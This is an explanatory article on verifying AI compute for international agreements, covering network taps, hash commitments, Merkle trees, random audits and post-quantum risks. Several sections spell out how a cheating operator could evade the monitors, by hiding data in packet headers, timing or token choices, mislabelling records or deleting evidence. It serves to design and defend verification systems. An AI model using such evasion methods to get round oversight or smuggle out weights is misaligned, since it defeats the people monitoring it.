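# Verification of AI Compute: Separating the Collection of Evidence from the Judgement of Compliance

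## What is compute verification, and why separate evidence from judgement?

Compute verification means monitoring the computer chips that train or run an AI system to check claims about how an organisation built or used the system. The United Nations (2025) defines verification in general as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. For advanced AI, verification could cover how a developer trained a model, which safety tests the developer ran, what those tests found and what people later used the model for.

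Most of the interest in compute verification comes from a bargaining problem. A government or company that limits its own AI work loses ground to a rival that only pretends to accept the same limit. An article in Lawfare argues that common safety rules let companies compete on equal terms only if there is robust evidence that nobody is secretly breaking them. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, apply the same reasoning to China and the United States. The two governments are still some way from needing verification. In mid-November 2026 their planned channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents was not yet operational, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Later that month they agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side explained how this would work,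 as Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

### What there is to monitor

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. A computer runs the model on examples, measures how wrong the output is and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this for thousands or millions of rounds. Inference is the use of the finished model to respond to a prompt. The computer runs the prompt through the weights in a forward pass, which produces one token, a small piece of the output. A long answer takes thousands of passes. Both training and inference run on AI chips, specialised processors such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, which companies install by the thousand in data centres.

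"Compute" is the field's word for the amount of calculation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a plain formula for it:

compute = peak operations per second of one chip × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips actually reach. If a company runs 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days, they perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. A rule about the size of training runs concerns this total, whereas a rule that caps how much capacity a cloud provider may rent to one customer concerns the speed available at a given moment.

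*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives several reasons to watch chips rather than other inputs to AI. Chips are physical objects that people can identify, count and track. Their supply chain has a few narrow bottlenecks, and their capacity is fairly easy to measure, while human skill is much harder to quantify. Another reason is scale. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that the largest training runs occupy hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, which leaves a large physical footprint.

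Finding the building reveals little about what its chips are used for, though. As Shavit also observes, training a beneficial model takes the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and the two differ at most in code and data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, but inspections are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. That would require a running record of what the chips computed, which would also contain the company's most valuable secrets and its customers' private messages.

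### Rules that a verifier might check

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers a deliberately demanding case in which the United States and China must each declare any training run above a set amount of compute before it can go ahead. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), the paper this section draws on most, describes a second kind of rule. Developers may run only models on an approved list, even inside their own company, and a model might qualify by passing a standard set of tests. The paper also suggests a list of banned uses, such as fraud and covert influence campaigns.

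These rules need different evidence. For the threshold rule, a reliable compute total for each run provides much of the evidence needed. For the approved list, the verifier has to know which model produced which output. Cankaya expects totals to be of little help with this, so the draft requires evidence that can identify every forward pass. Banned uses are harder still to detect, because the model itself may be legal. Cankaya considers them the most difficult violation to detect and reasons that a system able to catch them would also catch unapproved models and covert training.

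Compute verification does not cover small operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months, partly because verifying anything smaller would mean intruding on small clusters and consumer hardware.

### Prover and verifier

The field borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover runs the monitored hardware and claims to follow the rules. The verifier wants independent grounds for believing that claim. Within one country, these might be a company and its regulator. Between states, Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies, and the verifier is another such alliance that is willing to use the monitoring equipment to steal the prover's weights and code.

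So the system has to satisfy two parties who suspect each other for different reasons. This is easier because the prover is assumed to be a "covert adversary", willing to cheat only if it expects to get away with it. The verifier needs to catch the prover only once, so the prover would have to hide every violation.

Baker and colleagues ask separately whether the prover did what it declared, whether the declared work complied with the rules, and whether the prover did anything it failed to declare. The first two questions are easy to confuse, but a prover can be honest and still break the rules. For example, it might openly declare a deployment that lacked a required approval and hope that nobody notices. Checking that a record is accurate is a technical matter, while deciding whether the recorded activity was allowed means applying the rules and sometimes making a judgement call.

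### What a hash does

A verifier can use a hash to hold the prover to a record without reading it. A hash function is a fixed procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one comma in a thousand-page document gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can recover a document from its hash or find a second document with the same hash. The original data is called the preimage of the hash.

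Suppose the prover hands over a hash of a file today and keeps the file. A year later, the verifier asks for the file, hashes it the same way and compares the two hashes. If they match, the file has not changed. A hash used this way is called a commitment.

The hash should be held outside the prover's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a proposal for logging the actions of AI agents, warns that a log kept within the operator's own domain may show signs of tampering but still requires everyone to trust the operator. Hashing also doesn't make a record true. The hash of a false record only commits the prover to that record, so somebody has to examine the contents later.

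### The stages, and what each owes to whom

For example, a rule might allow developers to serve only approved models. In the system that Cankaya describes, a chatbot request enters the data centre and the answer leaves over a network cable. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on the cable, hashes all of it and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The tap doesn't identify which bytes belong to a chatbot. The prover keeps the original data and writes a manifest, its own list of claims about which workload each record belongs to.

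Months later the verifier picks that hash at random and issues a challenge. The prover feeds the preimage into an evaluation environment, an isolated set of computers inside its own facility. These computers check that the data matches the hash, run the declared model again to see whether it gives the recorded answer, and check the model against the approved list. If every check passes, the verifier may get back only the hash it asked about. If one fails, an investigation starts, and somebody then has to decide whether the prover broke the rule.

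| Stage | What happens | What it must guarantee | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | A device records what the monitored hardware did | The record is complete and accurate | Verifier |
| | | The device leaks nothing | Prover |
| Commitment | The device hashes the record and the verifier receives the hash | Nobody can alter the record afterwards | Both |
| Retention | The prover keeps the original data | The prover can still produce the preimage | Verifier |
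| Evaluation | Isolated computers examine a sample | The result is correct | Both |
| | | Only the agreed result comes out | Prover |
| Compliance determination | A responsible body decides whether the prover broke a rule | The decision-makers answer for the decision, and the prover can dispute it | Both, and any other parties to the agreement |

The commitment also protects the prover, because an honest prover can show that a record produced against it is a forgery. Retention has its own row because it can fail even when everything before it works. If the prover has deleted a file, even a correct hash cannot be used to show what the file contained, so Cankaya counts a missing preimage as a failed challenge. *OVIG* (2026), a design for checking AI training, similarly treats binding commitments, an unpredictable choice of what to audit and the continued availability of the evidence as separate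 assumptions.

Other authors divide the process slightly differently. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use four stages and design a device only for capture. They leave the replay and legal assessment of computations to a separate facility.

### Why keep the judgement out of the recorder

Cankaya states the split as a basic property of the system and summarises the approach as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". The paper is a single-author working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and was published partly so that specialists would point out its mistakes. The broad idea appeared earlier in Shavit's 2023 design, in which chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights, the prover keeps a transcript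 of the training, and inspectors later check a sample of chips against that transcript.

The best argument for separating evidence from judgement is probably that it keeps the recorder simple. The recorder sits inside the prover's data centre, handles everything confidential, and reports to a party the prover distrusts, so both sides will want to know exactly what it does. A circuit that only copies and hashes data can be small, with fixed functions and no software to attack. If the recorder also had to decide whether a conversation counts as fraud, it would need a large program, probably an AI model, and frequent updates, each of which would be another chance to tamper with it.

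Keeping the rules out of the recorder also lets the parties change the rules without new hardware. Baker and colleagues note that verifying very different rules involves much of the same problem, identifying which models, data and code the prover used, and that the infrastructure for running tests could be the same for any rule. If a later agreement bans a new use, the parties can write new screening software and keep the same taps. They can also run the new software on records already collected, so a cheater has to evade screening software that hasn't been written yet.

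The split also improves confidentiality to a degree. Only hashes and agreed results leave the site. However, the evaluation environment handles the secrets in readable form, partly on computers that the verifier controls, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits from there could matter. The environment also takes on the complexity that the split removes from the recorder. The prover still benefits, because the environment can fit in a small room with perhaps three server racks, which is much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

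Hashing every record takes little compute, but rerunning a model takes a lot. Once the data centre has committed to its records, the verifier can check a random sample of them. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, however much traffic the data centre handles.

### What the split costs

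Cankaya and colleagues expect the prover to store all the data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires, including material that a company might otherwise have deleted. An archive of prompts, answers and files in one place is an obvious target for spies and thieves, and hashing does not protect it.

The cost of storage depends on what is recorded. Cankaya and colleagues think that storing the traffic in and out of a data centre would cost a negligible fraction of the centre's budget. Recording the intermediate results of training costs more. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a system that commits to these results while a developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a narrower purpose) and later re-executes a sample of the work. The system added 11–36% to the cost of training across the models tested, and for a model with 14 billion weights it stored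 179–304 gigabytes for every 2,048 samples.

An evidence layer also exposes violations only after they happen. It does not prevent them, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* makes clear. How much this matters depends on the rule. If a company serves an unapproved model, a challenge the following week can still stop it. But when a state is caught secretly training a forbidden model, the model may already exist, and Shavit notes that its owners can then copy the weights undetectably. Separating evidence from judgement relies on deterrence, so it offers little protection against a prover who expects to achieve its goal before the audit. Devices that both record and enforce could block the violation itself, but this would put the judgement back into the hardware.

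Finally, separating evidence from judgement requires more people to cooperate. The prover must store and hand over data, both sides must supply and guard the evaluation computers (Cankaya wants a third party to supply some too), and some body must rule on the outcome. At each handover, an accident can look like cheating. A hash that fails to match could mean a forged record, or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in memory. Cankaya warns that treating every fault as a violation will wreck the agreement, while excusing every fault lets a cheater pass off violations as accidents. In the draft, Cankaya calls for testing to learn what ordinary faults look like, and for an agreed procedure of escalating disclosure that ends in a finding of either error or malice, but does not work out the details of that procedure.

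## How is evidence captured without revealing its content?

A network tap has to give the verifier a reliable record of a data centre's traffic without revealing the traffic's content. In the design that Cankaya and colleagues published in April 2026, the prover and the verifier each check the tap with their own equipment.

### From the request to the hash

A customer's question to a chatbot arrives at the data centre encrypted, and a gateway near the entrance decrypts it. The tap sits just behind that gateway, on the link to the servers that will answer, so it receives the question as plain text. Where a data centre also encrypts its internal traffic, the tap hashes the encrypted data, and the prover keeps the keys so that the evaluation environment can decrypt a sample later.

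The question travels in packets. Each packet has a payload, which holds part of the message, and headers, which contain the information needed to deliver the packet and reassemble the message. The servers run the model and send the answer back over the same link, often one token at a time, with about 200 bytes of labels added to each token. The link also carries other customers' conversations, file transfers, engineers' remote logins and the instructions that assign work to servers.

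The tap collects a group of packets without sorting them, hashes their payloads together and starts on the next group. For example, suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token each. If a 120-token answer is followed by a 70-token one, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The prover knows the grouping rule and keeps a table of which tokens went into which hash. The group size is a compromise. Hashing every packet separately would produce a huge number of hashes to store, while a single hash for a whole month would force the prover to rerun a month of work to answer one challenge.

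The headers stay out of the hash. Operators rarely keep them, and one missing number would make the hash impossible to reproduce.

The hash then leaves the building over an optical fibre, without a timestamp. In the working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya reasons that a malicious tap could hide information in the last digits of a timestamp, which the prover cannot check. Instead, the prover and the verifier each record when a hash reaches them. This changes the approach in Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, where the tap itself adds the time.

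### Hashes that someone could guess

A verifier can try to recover a hashed message by guessing it, hashing the guess and comparing the two hashes. This works when there are few possible messages. For example, a language model typically chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities in advance and read the model's answers by looking up each hash.

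Cankaya and colleagues work out how many tokens a hash must cover to prevent this. They assume an attacker with one chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining, which computes 200 trillion hashes per second, or about 5.2 × 10^20 in a month. If any token could follow any other, the chip could try every sequence of up to about four tokens. Real sentences are more predictable. If only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each step, the chip can cover longer sequences:

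log(5.2 × 10^20) ÷ log(1,000) ≈ 7 tokens

They therefore suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, which users would barely notice. Alternatively, the tap can hash 100 packets together, which makes guessing infeasible even with one token per packet. Timestamps inside the wrapper also prevent the attack if the verifier can't predict them.

### Why the tap does so little

Cankaya suggests a circuit for the tap that reads only enough of the headers to find where each payload begins, and never interprets the payload. Adding rules to recognise every kind of prompt or file could give attackers more to exploit.

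A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a suitable chip for this. Its owner sets its circuit after it leaves the factory, so a saboteur at the factory can't plan around the circuit. Cheap hardware can also handle the work. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that hashing about 410 gigabits per second would take up 13% of a mid-range FPGA that costs about $4,000.

This simplicity makes auditing more awkward. The verifier can't tell from a hash whether it covers a conversation or a software update, and the hashed groups split files at arbitrary points. The verifier must either challenge a stretch of hashes long enough to contain whole files or use the prover's manifest to find them. Cankaya hasn't settled whether a tap could safely recognise whole files, and asks expert readers for their view.

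### How each side checks the other's equipment

Even a simple circuit runs on a chip that its manufacturer could have sabotaged. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can do this by changing the distribution of chemical impurities in the silicon, which adds no components and is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, but according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

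Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* proposes to avoid the problem by "watching the watchers". The processor that computes the hashes can belong to the verifier, because the prover can see everything it sends. Its output runs through a passive optical splitter, which sends part of the light to the verifier and part to the prover. The simplest kind of splitter is two strands of glass fused together. It has no transistors or software, so both sides can inspect it under a microscope. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compares them with what the processor sent. If the processor had sent a fragment of the model's weights in place of a hash, it would not match the prover's hash.

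A malicious tap could send a correct hash while encoding a secret in slight changes to the light's timing or wavelength. To prevent this, the hashes pass through a gateway that the prover runs. The gateway converts the light into an electrical signal, then sends the same bits onward using its own laser and timing, which removes anything hidden in the original beam.

The prover's gateway could replace an inconvenient hash, so a splitter after the gateway returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the verifier's device, which compares it with what it originally sent. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, prevent either side from using its copy of the signal to interfere with the link.

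All this shows both sides that something is wrong, but they still need a channel for reporting it. Cankaya lists this alarm channel as an open problem because a state that has tampered with the equipment would also want to block the alarm.

### Messages hidden in ordinary traffic

The prover might also use the tap's link to send out the results of forbidden work disguised as normal traffic. The headers are a convenient hiding place because the tap doesn't hash them. For instance, when a data centre opens a connection, it chooses a port number, usually between 32,768 and 60,999. A free choice from that range can carry nearly 15 bits per connection.

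Cankaya and colleagues deal with this by adding an "active warden", a component that rewrites the headers. It fills unused space with zeros and replaces the port numbers with random ones, keeping a table of the originals so that replies still reach the right place. Some header fields have to be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack the connection. But if either side supplied the random numbers, it could hide messages in them. So a device from each side commits to a number, both devices reveal their numbers, and the warden uses a combination of the two that neither side could have controlled.

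The warden also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry no message. A delay of ten milliseconds would be tolerable for a chatbot, which typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token.

The answers themselves are a much bigger gap. Later re-execution can check whether a model really produced an answer, but small numerical differences between runs leave some uncertainty about which token it should have chosen. A prover could exploit that uncertainty to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, Cankaya and colleagues calculate the total:

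200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, the prover could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The estimate assumes that every chip runs at full capacity and that the prover controls all the outputs, so a real leak would probably be slower. Faked hardware failures are a far smaller risk because they could carry only about 1,000 bits per day. Cankaya and colleagues regard hidden messages in the answers as the main problem for further work. They expect this channel to shrink towards zero if developers can make inference exactly repeatable.

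### What the design assumes and what remains untested

Cankaya and colleagues assume that the tapped links are the only way out of the facility. That depends on guards, sensors and inspections, which they don't design. They focus on data centres that serve language models to outside customers, and they restrict only what leaves. A customer's question can contain almost anything, so a prover could send in instructions for a secret job. The tap makes it hard to get a large result out, but it protects much less against a useful result that is only a few bits long.

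Nobody has built the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues tested it as a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre is about 2,500 times faster. Most of the parts exist separately. Researchers at Rice University built a warden for fast links by reprogramming a network switch, but Cankaya thinks a treaty would need a warden hardwired into an FPGA, and no such warden exists yet. Security specialists would also have to attack the whole system to find its weaknesses. The hardware engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines taps with re-execution on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

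Stock exchanges provide the closest precedent. Deutsche Börse uses 60 FPGA-based devices in Frankfurt to copy, timestamp and store the traffic on its trading network, partly because European financial rules require timestamped evidence. Some traders have good reason to hide what they do, so the record has to be complete. This is good evidence that taps can capture fast traffic reliably, but weaker evidence for the treaty design, because the exchange runs its own taps and doesn't have to hide what they record from a hostile state that supplied them.

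### Where to put the taps

Customers' questions travel over the frontend link. Two other kinds of link run inside the data centre. Storage links connect the servers to the disks that hold datasets and model weights. Accelerator links connect the AI chips, or accelerators, to each other so that they can share one large calculation. The accelerator links carry tensors, the big arrays of numbers that a model produces as it works.

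The frontend link carries far less traffic than the accelerator links can. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 Nvidia chips running a chatbot at full capacity would produce 385,000 tokens per second. At 250 bytes for each token and its wrapper, that is less than one gigabit per second on the frontend link. The accelerator links leading out of the same unit could carry about 205,000 gigabits per second.

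| Link | What a tap captures | Realistic coverage | Parts, as a share of data centre cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontend | Prompts, answers, files, instructions to servers | All traffic | About 0.01% |
| Storage | Datasets and weights as the servers load or save them | Probably all, as hashes | About 0.3–0.5% |
| Accelerator | Tensors | Random samples | About 0.2–1.5% |

Frontend traffic is the most useful evidence for checking rules about how people use a model, because it contains the questions and answers. A tensor means little until somebody matches it to a declared job. But it is practically unique to the calculation that produced it, so a captured tensor can expose an undeclared job even if the results never leave the building.

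Storing all the accelerator traffic would cost too much. Cankaya suggests putting a splitter on every fibre between units and using an optical switch to connect one fibre at a time, chosen at random, to a recorder. The prover wouldn't know which fibre was being recorded. However, splitters work only on optical fibre, and many of the fastest links are copper cables inside a rack. Manufacturers keep putting more chips into each rack, so splitters miss more and more of the traffic. Similarly, Google's chips come in groups that can exceed 9,000, so a developer could complete a leading training run inside one group without any traffic passing through a splitter between groups.

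### How many chips should share a tap

The verifier and the prover also have to agree on the perimeter, the group of machines whose outside traffic passes through the tap. For inference, Cankaya thinks it could be as small as a few hundred accelerators. DeepSeek, for example, served its V3 and R1 models with groups of four servers to read prompts and groups of 18 to write answers. Each server has eight accelerators, so one group of each kind has 176. The tensors they constantly exchange stay inside the perimeter, and the traffic that crosses the tap is mostly text and files.

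Training a large model spreads the work over many such units, which each process different examples and then combine their results to update the weights. If the perimeter contained only a few hundred of the chips, this exchange would cross the tap at every update. So either the perimeter has to contain the whole training run, which may mean the entire cluster, or the taps have to handle accelerator traffic. The experiments in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* use the same difference in communication to show that a limit on the bandwidth between groups of chips can separate training from inference.

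A large perimeter makes the verifier's job harder because frontend taps reveal nothing directly about communication between the chips inside it. A prover with thousands of chips behind one tap has more room for a secret job than one with a few hundred.

### What the taps would cost

Cankaya bases the frontend estimate on a data centre with 200,000 chips. Chatbot traffic would come to about 600 gigabits per second, which Cankaya multiplies by 100 to allow for everything else on the link. Handling that much traffic would take about 300 optical transceivers at $450 each and 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each, for a total of $885,000. xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre of this size, cost about $9.3 billion, so the parts would add roughly 0.01% to the cost.

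The figure covers only parts. It excludes the physical security that stops people from running a cable around the tap, and that security could easily cost more than the parts. Cankaya also had no data on what crosses the edge of an AI data centre, so the factor of 100 is a guess. Even if the true cost were 50 times higher, it would still be below 1% of the data centre's cost.

The operator may care more about a tap's reliability than its purchase price. A failed frontend tap cuts the servers off from their customers, and Cankaya estimates that a 256-chip unit might earn $100,000 a day.

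The prover also has to pay for storage. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 100,000 chips working at full speed would send out 1,260 petabytes in a year, which would fit on about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. That figure covers one copy and excludes the electricity and machines needed to run the drives. But it also assumes that the prover stores the full wrapper around every token without compression. Dropping that assumption could cut the volume by a factor of a hundred or more.

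The estimates for the internal links are rougher. For storage links, Cankaya gives 0.3–0.5% of the cost of the data centre in one place and 0.6–0.75% in another. The listed prices add up to the lower range, unless the prover must also replace some of its optical equipment. For accelerator links, the low estimate of 0.2% is for sampling one part in 10,000 of the traffic between units, and taps deeper inside the network cost more.

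### Can a splitter keep up with the fastest links?

The estimates for the internal links also depend on passive splitters working at very high speeds. Modern links send 53 to 112 billion pulses of light per second (53 to 112 gigabaud). A splitter diverts some of the link's light, and at these speeds there is little to spare.

Cankaya considers a splitter that diverts 10% of the light to the tap. At 56 gigabaud, the light reaching the tap would range from slightly too weak for the best simple receiver to nearly twice as strong as it needs, depending on the laser. At 112 gigabaud, the light would be too weak for any simple receiver yet demonstrated, so the tap would need an amplifier. More sensitive detectors are on sale for the slower links.

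Diverting light to the tap also weakens the signal on the working link. Measurements from Meta's data centres show that some links already receive much less light than others, and Cankaya expects that losing another 10% would cause noticeably more failures. Even a brief failure can interrupt a training job that uses thousands of chips. Diverting only 5% would be safer for the link but would leave the tap with half as much light.

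Amodo is testing whether splitting works under realistic conditions. Its technical assessment, *Network Tapping for AI Verification*, compares different kinds of tap, and Cankaya describes it as focusing on reliability, delay and how much light the links can spare. Frontend taps don't depend on the result, because they receive the signal and resend it at full strength. If splitters prove unreliable at these speeds, verifiers may have to rely on frontend taps alone for some time, at least in existing data centres.

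## How do commitments and random checks make the record binding?

A hash can hold the prover to a record only if it works as a commitment. A good commitment is binding, meaning the party that made it can't later pass off a different record as the original, and hiding, meaning nobody can learn anything about the record from the commitment alone.

The coin flip that supplies random numbers to the active warden needs commitments that are both hiding and binding. Suppose the prover's device picks 0110 and the verifier's device picks 1011. Each device sends a commitment to its number before either device reveals its own. They then combine the numbers with XOR, which gives a 1 wherever the digits differ, so the result is 1101. If the commitments weren't hiding, one side could read the other's number early and choose its own to get any result it liked. If they weren't binding, one side could wait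 for the other to reveal and then swap its number. Even with a good commitment, whoever reveals last learns the result first and can fake a crash to avoid it, so the parties have to treat repeated crashes as suspicious.

Hash functions are binding because nobody can find two files with the same hash. They are less reliable at hiding.

### Hiding data that someone could guess

The guessing attack from the previous section works because the same input always gives the same hash. The standard repair is to mix in a random value:

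commitment = hash(random value, record)

To open the commitment, the prover reveals both the random value and the record. An attacker who guesses the record correctly still has to guess the random value, which has about 10^77 possibilities if it is 256 bits long. Adding the random value leaves the commitment just as binding.

Cankaya and colleagues rely on hashing more data at once and on timestamps that the verifier can't predict, rather than adding a random value. They note that future formats might leave out the timestamps to save storage. Their suggestion of sending at least ten tokens at a time assumes that about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each step. In a legal notice or a standard refusal, only ten may be plausible at each step, and the same Bitcoin-mining chip could then try every sequence of about 20 tokens in a month. Hashing 100 packets together would still prevent this.

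However, the verifier may be able to recognise a file it already has, whatever the group size. If the prover downloads a public model, the verifier could hash pieces of that model and search for the hashes in the record. It would have to guess how the tap had grouped the packets, but a match would reveal that the prover had downloaded the model.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a different approach, in which the verifier's equipment commits to traffic that is already encrypted. The secret key then serves much the same purpose as a random value. Cankaya and colleagues warn that anyone free to choose the key could use that choice to send hidden messages. The same is true of a random value. A malicious tap could try different values until the hash began with a few bits of a secret, and the prover would find nothing wrong when it recomputed the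 hash. Both sides could prevent this by taking the value from their coin flip. Cankaya's working draft doesn't discuss random values either, so this looks like a real gap, though an easy one to fill.

### Proving that one record belongs to a million

Hashing small records separately produces a lot of hashes. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a data centre with 100,000 chips would generate 200 petabytes of hashes a year if every token had its own. Hashing 150 tokens together would cut this to about 1.3 petabytes.

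The verifier can reduce its own storage much further with a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. For example, take four records, A, B, C and D:

1. Hash each record.
2. Hash the hashes of A and B together, and do the same for C and D.
3. Hash those two results together. The final hash is called the root.

Changing any record changes the root. To prove that C belongs to the tree, the prover gives the verifier C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The verifier hashes C, uses the other two hashes to recompute the root, and checks that it gets the same root. A proof for a tree of four records needs two hashes besides C, and each doubling of the number of records adds one more.

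In a tree of 1,048,576 (2^20) records, the prover can show that a record belongs to the tree with 20 hashes, one per level, which take 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The verifier needs to keep only the 32-byte root instead of 34 megabytes of separate hashes. Doing this for the whole year's traffic would shrink the 200 petabytes of hashes to about 190 gigabytes of roots.

However, the proof for C reveals the hash of D. If D is a short message and was hashed without a random value, the verifier can try to guess D from the hash without challenging it.

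In Cankaya's design, the taps send every hash to the verifier, so the tree is optional. Cankaya suggests one to guard against a prover that drops inconvenient hashes before they reach the verifier. The tap would add records to a growing set of Merkle trees and regularly sign the roots. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. If a hash went missing, the next signed root wouldn't match the hashes the verifier had received.

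### Fixing the time and the group size

A commitment proves little if the prover makes it after learning which records the verifier will check. Since the tap sends no timestamp, the prover and the verifier each note when a hash arrives. Their clocks will differ slightly, so they need to agree on how large a difference to ignore. Signed roots can establish the order of the hashes even if the two disagree about the exact times.

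They also have to fix the group size in advance. If the prover could decide where each group ended, it would have another way to hide messages and another excuse for a hash that didn't match. Smaller groups let the verifier check less data at a time, so it can run more checks with the same amount of computing. Cankaya lists the best group size as an open question.

### What the prover has to declare

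Cankaya proposes two versions of the manifest. The private manifest stays with the prover until the verifier issues a challenge. It contains the details needed to check a job, such as the tokens and a compressed sample of the numbers the model produced while running it. The public manifest goes to the verifier and contains only broad labels, such as "answer to a prompt" for one range of hashes and "file download" for the next. The prover doesn't have to provide a public manifest, but without one the verifier can't choose what kind of record to challenge.

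A rival could use even broad labels to work out how busy a company's chatbot is, or when the company moves large files.

The verifier has to draw some of its challenges from all the hashes, whatever their labels. If it challenged only the records labelled as answers, a cheating prover could hide forbidden answers by labelling them as file downloads. The evaluation environment compares the label of each challenged record with the actual data, so a prover that uses false labels risks being caught.

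The prover should also commit to the private manifest soon after the work. Otherwise it could wait for a challenge and then invent whichever explanation best fitted the data. Cankaya doesn't set a deadline, but a hash of each day's manifest would be enough.

### How long the prover must keep the data

The agreement has to set a minimum period for keeping preimages. If the minimum is only a month, a cheater who goes unchallenged for that month can legally delete the evidence. Cankaya and colleagues note that the prover may want to keep preimages for longer, in case it needs to prove its innocence.

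A missing preimage has to count as a failed challenge, because otherwise a cheater could delete its most incriminating files and blame a broken hard drive. The verifier can't tell the two cases apart, so the prover has to bear the risk of losing data. An honest prover that loses one record in 10,000 should expect to fail about one of every 10,000 challenges, so it will want to keep at least two copies of everything.

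The data must also be exact, because one wrong byte changes the hash. Cankaya would let the prover regenerate the traffic instead of storing it. But an ordinary operating system may split the same message into packets differently each time, so the prover would need networking software that always splits it the same way.

### Could advances in code-breaking undermine old evidence?

An agreement might last for decades, and code-breaking will improve in that time. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Post-quantum methods are designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. But the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that AI has not yet created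 an "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported.

The two statements are compatible. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam explains in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that the joint statement is about attacks today, while the NSA is worried about adversaries who collect encrypted data now and decrypt it years later. It is still hard for outsiders to judge the danger, because AI companies have told the government about discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography in use, but the agencies haven't named the systems affected, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

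An attacker can't collect hashes and decrypt them later, because a hash doesn't contain the record; 32 bytes can't hold a gigabyte of data. Faster computers would only let an attacker test more guesses, which is another reason to add a random value. The archive of original data is a more attractive target than the hashes.

Signatures are more vulnerable to quantum computers than hashes are. The security of RSA, a widely used signature method, depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. A large quantum computer could do this quickly with Shor's algorithm and then forge signatures. Hash functions have no comparable structure to exploit. The best general quantum attack on them, Grover's algorithm, reduces a search of 2^256 possibilities to about 2^128 steps. That is still far out of reach, and a longer hash restores the lost security.

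The NSA's list of approved algorithms follows this logic (Stern 2026, conference slides). It keeps SHA-384 and SHA-512, long versions of an existing hash function, but requires a new signature method, ML-DSA-87, for general use. Cankaya and colleagues base their estimates on 256-bit hashes. With SHA-384, the Merkle proof above would grow from 640 to 960 bytes.

If someone broke the tap's signature method in 2035, they could forge a signed hash and date it 2027. The prover would still be bound by its old commitments, because the verifier received the real hashes in 2027 and kept them. But if the verifier accused the prover of cheating, the signature would no longer prove to a third party that the verifier hadn't invented the hash. The parties could avoid this by giving copies of the roots to a neutral body. They could also avoid it by signing the old roots again with a newer method while the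 old one was still secure, and one new signature can cover a million records.

A weakness in the hash function itself would be more serious, but old records might well remain binding. Attackers usually learn to create two files with the same hash long before they can find a match for an existing file. To use such a pair, the prover would have needed both files ready when it made the commitment.

Upgrading the taps would be difficult. The NSA warns that when signatures are built into hardware, "their cryptographic algorithms may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime", as quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). It wants equipment that can switch algorithms easily, whereas Cankaya prefers fixed circuits. An FPGA's owner can change its circuit, but both sides would then have to test the tap again.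 It may be better to put the signing in a separate part that the parties can replace without touching the rest.

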